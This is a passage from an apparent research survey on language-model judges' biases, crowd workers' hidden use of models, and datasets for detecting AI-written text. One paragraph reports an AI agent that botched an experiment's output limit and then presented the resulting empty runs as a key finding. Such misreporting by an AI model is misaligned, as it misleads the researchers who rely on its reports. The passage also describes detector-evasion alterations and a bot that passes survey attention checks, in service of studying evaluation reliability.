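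The baseline does less than the researchers intended because it doesn't depend on which style the judge prefers. Either answer in a pair by other models can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still get a positive score. The experiment therefore shows that many models prefer their own kind of text to text with the same grade, but not that they prefer it because it is theirs. The grades were also rough, since the two graders differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the margin that counted as equal.

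Shared errors can also look like favouritism. Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, reports that strong models overestimate their own accuracy and that, on questions they get wrong, their accuracy as judges drops more than weaker models' does. A model that makes an error in its own answers will naturally accept the same error in an answer it is grading.

A language model may well also miss mistakes in method when grading if it doesn't recognise them in its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

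### Preference for model text over human text

A language-model judge could treat all models equally and still favour their writing over people's. Laurito and colleagues tested for this bias in a 2025 PNAS paper modelled on studies of hiring discrimination. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several freely available models choose between two consumer products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently tended to choose the item a model had described. People given the same choices picked those items less often.

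This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose model judges preferred human summaries in at least 70% of comparisons. In their experiment, though, the human summaries contained more of the important information, and the judges graded content separately from style. In the product comparison, the two descriptions were meant to cover the same thing, so the choice depended on how they were written. Model judges may therefore be safest to use when texts differ clearly in content and least safe when a human text and a model text are about equally good, as is increasingly the case in comparisons between people and the best models.

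### What the repairs fix

The easiest way to correct for a judge's position bias is to swap the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Researchers with many comparisons can instead randomize the order, which keeps the bias from favoring either model but makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a judge is consistent on 65% of pairs and prefers model A in 70% of those. On the other pairs it always picks the first answer, which is A's half the time. A then wins 63% of comparisons, and detecting a win rate 13 points above 50% takes about 2.4 times as many judgements as detecting one 20 points above.

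Leaving out a model's verdicts on itself removes the most direct form of self-preference. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, excluding these verdicts reversed the ranking of human and model for some combinations of model and quality. But the remaining judges may come from the same company or share the same tastes. The GPT-5-based grader mentioned above agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Each model also faces a slightly different set of judges, so one may get a more generous set than another.

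A panel of models from different companies helps when the models' errors are unrelated, just as a majority vote helped with the five freelancers who judged news articles. If all the models prefer padded answers or model-written prose, their majority vote is as biased as any one of them, and its consistency may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Other fixes change what the judge sees or has to answer. Feng found that altering the answers to disguise their authorship can reduce self-preference and make judges more accurate, though not every alteration helps. Yang and colleagues had biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which cut the bias by 31.5% on average. Putting the correct solution in the prompt works well for questions that have one, but can't be done for tasks such as judging a short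 story. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt, six times when it had to reason first and three times when it had the solution.

Checking the judge against expert labels is the only one of these repairs that measures the remaining bias. Suppose a judge prefers model A in 58% of 10,000 comparisons, and experts label 400 of the same pairs. On those 400, the judge prefers A 59% of the time and the experts 51%. The judge overstates A's win rate by eight points, so the corrected rate for the full set is 58% minus eight points, or 50%.

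The expert labels limit how precise the correction can be. If the judge and the experts agree on 80% of the 400 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 54%. The 400 expert labels alone would have given an interval nearly as narrow, so the 10,000 model verdicts add only as much precision as about 90 more expert labels would. With 95% agreement, they would add as much as roughly 1,300. A model judge therefore saves a lot of expert time where it is nearly always right, but little on the difficult comparisons where researchers most want help. The labels also go out of date, because changing the judge, the prompt or the kind of text can change the bias.

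### When human raters use models themselves

All of these checks assume that the human verdicts come from humans. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues reran a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk and estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a classifier trained to spot ChatGPT's text. The estimate rests on only 46 summaries, so the true share could lie well outside that range. In a later experiment, the same team estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste, roughly halved that share.

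Online survey panels have the same problem. Simone Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on one popular platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. In PNAS the same year, the political scientist Sean Westwood described a program that answers surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless participants. His result shows that a program can do this, but not how often it happens in real surveys.

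These figures mostly concern writing tasks. People who only have to click on the better of two texts have less reason to cheat by using a model, but this is harder to detect because a click leaves no text for detection software to examine. Tests in which readers guess whether a person or a model wrote something offer an indirect check, since the best models now get nearly all such questions right. Participants in the 2026 experiment by Kalashnikova and colleagues were right 59% of the time. If a model had been right 95% of the time and the people not using one had been guessing, at most a fifth of the answers could have come from a model, so most participants apparently did the work themselves.

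Researchers often screen workers by keeping those whose ratings match an expert's, but this may not help, because a worker who pastes everything into a strong model could pass more easily than a careful person. Supervising raters in person would prevent this but cost much more.

Even a minority of such workers can distort a comparison. Suppose people agree with a model judge on 70% of pairs, but a third of the raters copy their answers from that model. Measured agreement is then 80%, which makes the model look like a better substitute for people than it is. When the workers write the texts, copying instead lowers the measured result for people. If judges prefer summaries written by people to a model's 70% of the time, but a third of the "human" summaries come from that model, the human win rate falls to about 63%. Researchers would conclude that people write less well than they do, or that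 judges can hardly tell the two apart, because part of the comparison was between the model and itself.

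## Which datasets were built in response, and what does each repair?

If a model wrote a third of the "human" summaries in a study, no scoring method can make the result reliable. Researchers need texts of known origin, output from models that people still use, and judgements that another team can check. Several teams have published datasets to meet these needs. Each dataset mainly repairs one fault in earlier material, such as outdated models, mixed authorship, vague quality ratings, or human text already in models' training data.

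### Text from newer models

When ChatGPT appeared, existing collections of model text were out of date. TuringBench, a 2021 set of 200,000 texts from people and 19 models, had nothing more advanced than GPT-3. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Guo, Zhang and colleagues published HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023). They entered 37,175 questions that people had already answered into ChatGPT's website, each in a new conversation. About two-thirds of the questions were in English and the rest in Chinese. HC3 has about 81,000 human answers and 44,000 from ChatGPT, on subjects including finance, medicine and law.

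The "experts" in the title are mostly anonymous. About 88% of the English human answers come from a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old. For the English medical questions, the human answers average 93 words and ChatGPT's average 210, so a program could tell many of them apart by counting words.

Guo and colleagues also ran a reader test with 17 volunteers. Eight used ChatGPT often and nine had never heard of it. Each reader saw either two answers to a question or only one.

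| Readers | What they saw | ChatGPT answers spotted, English | ChatGPT answers spotted, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| frequent users | a pair | 90% | 93% |
| frequent users | one answer | 81% | 86% |
| newcomers | one answer | 48% | 54% |

The 90% for experienced readers and the 48% for inexperienced readers come from different tasks, though people often quote them together as the gap between the two groups. On single English answers, the gap is 81% to 48%. Both of these figures are true positive rates. Guo and colleagues did not report how many human answers readers mistook for ChatGPT's, so we can't tell whether the inexperienced readers were guessing. Their accuracy would be 50% if they called 48% of the human answers machine-written, and 64% if they called only 20% of them machine-written.

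The frequent users also chose the more helpful answer in each pair, and picked ChatGPT's for 57% of the English questions. For medicine the share was 23%, perhaps because ChatGPT answered at length where a person gave direct advice. The results for single subjects are rough, with about 30 questions per subject and two to five readers for each. HC3 remains a good record of how the first ChatGPT answered questions, but it includes no other model.

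### More models, languages and disguises

*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) widened the range to six models and seven languages. The researchers started from 35,798 human texts, including Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, peer reviews and news. The models wrote counterparts from a title or a question, for a total of 147,895 texts. The researchers used two to eight prompts per model and required at least 1,000 characters, which reduces the length problem in HC3. They also looked for giveaways such as bullet points, because a detector can learn to recognise formatting from them.

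Coverage is thinner than it appears from the totals, because only the English data includes text from all six models. In the other languages, the machine text comes from ChatGPT, sometimes with text-davinci-003 as well.

M4 showed that detectors may generalize poorly beyond their training examples. A classifier trained on ChatGPT's Urdu news was 99.9% accurate on Urdu but 50–51% accurate on every other language. GPTZero, which was not trained on M4, detected 87% of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles, 26% of its scientific abstracts and 0.2% of text-davinci-003's abstracts. Nearly every detector that was not trained on text by BLOOMz, a freely available multilingual model, failed on it. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues warn that M4 is probably not broad enough to train a general detector or serve as a standard test.

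*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, which is that developers tested detectors on easy text. It contains 14,971 human documents of eight kinds, from recipes to poetry, and 11 models wrote a counterpart to each. The models either always chose the most probable word or drew one at random, and the researchers also ran freely available models with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of words the model has already used.

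RAID also includes 11 altered versions of every text, each made with a method someone might use to fool a detector, such as swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, inserting invisible spaces, deleting articles like "the" or replacing words with synonyms. These alterations account for most of the dataset's often-quoted size of over six million. It has 509,014 machine texts and 14,971 human ones, and 12 versions of each (the original and 11 alterations) make 6,287,820.

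RAID also changed how researchers report results. Dugan and colleagues set detectors' thresholds so that each flagged 5% of the human texts, and compared how much machine text each caught. ZeroGPT could not meet that standard, because its false positive rate was at least 16.9% at every threshold. Originality caught 85% of the unaltered machine texts but 9% after some letters were replaced with look-alikes, while GPTZero's rate fell by 0.3 points. Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the most probable next word, but 0.1% of those that Mistral, a smaller free model, wrote by random sampling with a repetition penalty.

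Most of the detectors also did better on instruction-tuned models than on base models. GPTZero detected 96% of the texts from the tuned version of Mistral and 29% of those from the base version, which fits the evidence that tuning gives text a recognisable style.

RAID covers only English, and its newest models date from 2023. Dugan and colleagues expected it to become outdated and expected developers to adapt their detectors to its particular tricks. They withheld the labels for 10% of the data and listed detectors trained on RAID in a separate section of the public ranking.

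By late 2026 researchers had largely stopped using HC3, M4 and RAID. Desai and colleagues combined 24 public datasets to test current detectors, and none of the three is included by name. Most of the 24 are from 2025 or 2026, and many cover one kind of writing, such as peer reviews or student essays. Geng and Poibeau doubt that there will be a lasting standard dataset, because models keep changing and people use them in too many ways for one collection to represent. Pooling many small datasets, as researchers did in 2026, is a reasonable way to cover more of those uses.

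### Who had the ideas and who wrote the words

All three datasets assume that a text has one author. In August 2026 the detector Pangram labelled a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and he replied that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, the paper's opinion editor, defended the piece, saying it expressed Druckenmiller's own argument. Both men could be right, since Pangram classifies text only by its wording.

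*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of who supplied a text's ideas from the question of who wrote its prose. The ideas are what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order. The prose is the words that express them. The distinction comes from Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 theory of writing, which treated planning a text and putting the plan into words as separate activities. A person or a model can do either, which gives four combinations. Desai and colleagues sorted their 36,427 documents into these combinations.

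| | Person wrote the prose | Model wrote the prose |
|---|---|---|
| Person had the ideas | 11,689 | 8,539 |
| Model had the ideas | 50 | 16,149 |

Researchers can make three of these combinations quickly, because a model can write or reword thousands of texts in a day. Texts that put a model's ideas into a person's own words take longer, because people have to write them. All 50 documents of that kind come from TwiceTold, which Rajendhran and colleagues built for the purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote stories of about 500 words, and software reduced each to an outline of its events. Seventeen computer science students and faculty members then wrote 50 new stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. They wrote in person because the researchers feared that crowd workers would use a model.

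Pangram 4 flagged all 50 of the model's originals but only 8% of the human retellings. Character names that models overuse, such as Mara, probably carried over through the outlines and triggered those few flags. IdeaLens, the researchers' own detector, classifies an outline of the document rather than its wording. It flagged 96% of the originals and 68% of the retellings. Twelve of the 16 retellings it missed had fantasy or speculative elements, and the missed stories generally added new events or worldbuilding details. IdeaLens may have been wrong about these, or the writers may have added enough of their own ideas that "the model's ideas" was no longer the right label.

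Fifty stories are also very few, so the 95% interval for IdeaLens's 68% runs from 54% to 79%. Desai and colleagues average a detector's accuracy over the four combinations with equal weight, so one TwiceTold story moves the average by half a point, while one of the 16,149 fully model-written texts barely moves it. On their smaller sample, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 88.3% accuracy in identifying who had the ideas and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 79.5%, but 16 stories account for 8 of the 8.8 points between them.

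A high score on TwiceTold alone can also mislead, because a model can score well by attributing ideas to models too readily. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite correctly attributed the ideas to a model in 98% of the retellings, better than almost any stronger model. But it also wrongly did so in about half of the texts where a model had only put a person's ideas into words.

For IdeaShift, a second dataset from the same team, the researchers took 500 web documents, extracted an outline of each, and had GPT-5.6 models write new versions from increasingly detailed prompts, ranging from a bare topic to the full outline. Among versions based on human documents, IdeaLens flagged 95% of those written from a topic alone and 7% of those written from the full outline. Its flag rate dropped most when the prompts began to include the outline's content as well as its structure. Pangram flagged 92% of the full-outline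 versions, correctly, because a model wrote their prose. The dataset's weak point is that the researchers relied on Pangram's labels to decide which web documents were human.

### When an edited text counts as a model's

People use models to correct and polish text far more often than these clean cases suggest, and datasets label the result differently. One definition that Geng and Poibeau quote covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". Desai and colleagues use a similar definition, while Pangram's excludes text that a model has only lightly edited.

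Whether a detector's result counts as an error can depend on the rule for labeling the text. In GEDE, a 2025 set of student essays, a model made minor corrections to some essays and rewrote others while keeping their content. Pangram 4 flagged 55% of the corrected essays and 94% of the rewritten ones. If a corrected essay still counts as the student's, the 55% are false positives. If it counts as the model's, Pangram missed the other 45%. IdeaLens flagged 0.5% of the corrected essays and 2.6% of the rewritten ones, which is nearly perfect if the label depends on whose ideas an essay contains and useless if it depends on who wrote the sentences.

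A dataset can avoid the dispute over labels by recording what happened to each text, such as what the model was asked to do and how many words changed, and letting users decide on the label. A school that allows spellchecking and a magazine that bans all AI help could then use the same data with different cut-offs.

### Counting facts instead of rating summaries

In existing datasets of quality judgements, raters often disagree about the same summaries, and the systems they rated are old. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) built the RoSE dataset, described in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, to get more reliable judgements. They broke each human reference summary into atomic content units, short statements of one fact each. Crowd workers who had passed a test then marked which of these units a program's summary contained.

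One possible set of units for the earlier example, "The city council voted on Monday to close the old library", is that the council voted to close a library, that the vote to close it was on Monday, and that the library is old. The paraphrase about councillors who decided this week to shut a historic library contains two of the three and scores 0.67. The summary that reports a vote to keep the old library contains one and scores 0.33. ROUGE-1 ranked them the other way round, giving the paraphrase 0.20 and the summary 0.91.

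Long summaries contain more facts simply by being long, so RoSE also has an adjusted score,

adjusted score = (units found / all units) × e^(min(0, (1 − L/R)/α)),

where L and R are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference, and α sets how harsh the penalty is. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its full score. The researchers chose α so that the scores no longer depended on length. A system called GSum, whose summaries averaged 78 words against 55 for the references, dropped from 44.5 to 34.9 out of 100. GLOBAL, at 56 words, dropped only from 36.4 to 34.1, so a lead of eight points shrank to less than one.

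RoSE has about 22,000 judged summaries of 2,500 news stories and chat conversations. The researchers wrote the 21,800 units themselves, which accounted for much of the more than 150 hours of work. The crowd workers agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections. RoSE's size also makes small differences between programs easier to detect. When two programs' ROUGE-1 recall scores differed by one to two points, a test on 100 documents had about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference, and a test on 500 had about a 50% chance.

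The most useful result came from a side experiment on 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Workers rated the same summaries twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once without seeing the article and once with it.

| Summary by | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Share of content units found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 3.72 | 3.76 | 26.8% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 36.7% |
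| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 42.9% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 29.5% |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | not applicable |

Seeing the article hardly changed the ratings. Across 12 older systems, ratings with and without it had a correlation of 0.93, and both rose with summary length. For the four workers examined closely, a worker's rating with the article correlated more strongly with their own rating without it (0.40) than with other workers' ratings of the same summary (0.19). The workers apparently rated summaries by their own taste in writing, as one would expect if fluency drives quick judgements.

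GPT-3.5's low share of content units doesn't show that its summaries were poor, though. The units come from the websites' bullet points, which other raters had also found weak. A summary that chose different but equally important facts would score low. RoSE gets judges to agree on whether a summary contains a fact, but it doesn't measure whether the fact was worth including.

### How RoSE has aged, and what has followed it

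Nearly all the systems in RoSE date from 2022 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 appears only in the side experiment. Researchers still use the labels, mostly for new purposes. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) used them to train software that extracts and matches units automatically. *PreSumm* (2025) used them to predict, from a document alone, how well systems would summarise it. Because the scores come from older systems, PreSumm learns which documents were hard for BART and its contemporaries.

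*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) tests model judges on RoSE, partly because its labels were very unlikely to be in the training data of OpenAI's models. That reason is weaker for models trained after the labels went online.

The best current counterpart to RoSE is the 2026 comparison of people and recent models by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues. It returned to ratings from 1 to 5, but its judges agreed with each other about as well as RoSE's did. Choosing judges carefully and asking about content separately may therefore achieve much of what counting content units does, with less work. Counting units still depends less on the judges' taste, because they decide only whether a fact appears.

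Labels of factual errors become outdated in the same way. Pu and colleagues marked every unsupported sentence in GPT-4's summaries from 2023, and other researchers can reuse such labels to test fact-checking software. But later models may make different mistakes. Fact-checking software built around older models had already misjudged GPT-3.5 in 2022.

The strongest judgements of writing quality come from experts, and there are few of them. The headache specialists made 50 blind comparisons, and 28 people with creative writing degrees judged the literary passages. LAMP, a 2025 collection of model-written fiction and essays that people then edited, offers another kind of judgement. Unlike a rating out of 5, an edit marks the exact place where a reader wanted something different.

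### Text that is certainly human and certainly new

Model developers train on the public web, so a model may have seen a test text and its label. To avoid this contamination, researchers use texts published after the model's training cutoff, as Pu and colleagues did for their 2023 test. Desai and colleagues argue that only text published after the model's release is completely safe. The cutoff a company announces usually applies only to the original training on web text, and later stages such as instruction tuning can add newer material.

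It is hard to find text that is both new to the models and known to be human. Writing from before late 2022 is almost certainly by a person, but any current model may have trained on it. Models haven't trained on writing from this autumn, but some of it may be AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A researcher who gathered recent pages and assumed they were all human would conclude that a perfect detector wrongly flags about a quarter of human writing.

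Filtering the pages with a detector only hides the problem. Rajendhran and colleagues trained IdeaLens on a million web documents that Pangram had labelled, which is an easy way to get a large collection. But if you test detectors on such labels, every disagreement with Pangram counts as an error, even when Pangram was wrong.

An old date doesn't guarantee that a web page's text is human-written either, because the text may have changed since then. Desai and colleagues found supposedly pre-2022 web snippets with AI-written summaries attached, and spam produced by older translation software. They excluded 2,002 of their 11,689 "fully human" documents, including all the non-English ones, when measuring false positives.

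Some sources meet both requirements, including unpublished writing from before ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues used 15,136 unpublished reviews, written by 3,342 researchers for the machine learning conference ICML 2020, to see whether a model could name an anonymous author. Such text would suit a detection test equally well. But only the team member who had helped run the conference could work with the reviews, so other researchers can't check the result, and publishing the reviews would make them useless for testing future models.

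The other source is commissioned writing, like the summaries that Zhang and colleagues bought from freelancers. A writer in a supervised room produces text that is certainly human and new, and the researchers know what instructions the writer had. Commissioning is expensive, which is why TwiceTold has 50 stories while RAID has six million texts.

### How soon a new model makes a set stale

| Dataset | Size | Most advanced model in it | What it repairs | Main limit now |
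|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 (2023) | 125,000 answers | first ChatGPT | earlier sets had no ChatGPT text | one model, mostly Reddit answers |
| M4 (2023) | 148,000 texts | GPT-4 | one language or one model at a time | only GPT-3.5 models outside English |
| RAID (2024) | 6.3 million texts, 524,000 before alteration | GPT-4 | test text that was too easy | English only, known tricks |
| TwiceTold (2026) | 50 retellings, 50 originals | GPT-5.6 Sol | no human prose from a model's ideas | very small |
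| IdeaShift (2026) | versions of 500 documents | GPT-5.6 | unknown share of human ideas | depends on Pangram's labels |
| RoSE (2022) | 22,000 judged summaries | GPT-3.5, on 100 articles only | raters who disagree | old systems, weak references |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 reviews | none | human text that models have seen | private |

Companies now release models faster than researchers can publish. Between 24 April and 17 November 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 in four steps, about one every seven weeks. TwiceTold used a model from July, and two newer generations were out when the paper appeared in October. The strongest model Desai and colleagues tested was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released about ten days after they finished collecting recent public writing. That writing does postdate the model's announced cutoff of June.

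Old text can remain useful after a new release, because a company's style can outlast a version. In M4, a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers from March 2023 detected 99.8% of those from September. One trained on the September answers detected 92% of the March ones, so the style had shifted a little. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the company behind about 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, including texts from two models released after it.

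But a style can also change completely between two versions. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6 to their maker, the Chinese company Moonshot. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed nearly all the texts by the next model, Kimi K3, to Claude. A dataset built on K2.6 would therefore be a poor guide to K3. A detection dataset may stay useful for at least six months if a company only updates a model, but may miss a new family of models from the first day. A dataset for judging quality becomes outdated sooner, because a result such as "people write better summaries" applies only to the models tested.

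The human texts in a dataset stay useful longer than the machine texts. Desai and colleagues list an extension of StoryScope, a short-story dataset, that adds 980 stories by newer models to the existing human ones. RAID's prompts are templates filled with the titles of its human documents, so anyone could run them on a current model and get nearly 15,000 new texts. Once models have trained on the human texts too, researchers need people to write new ones.
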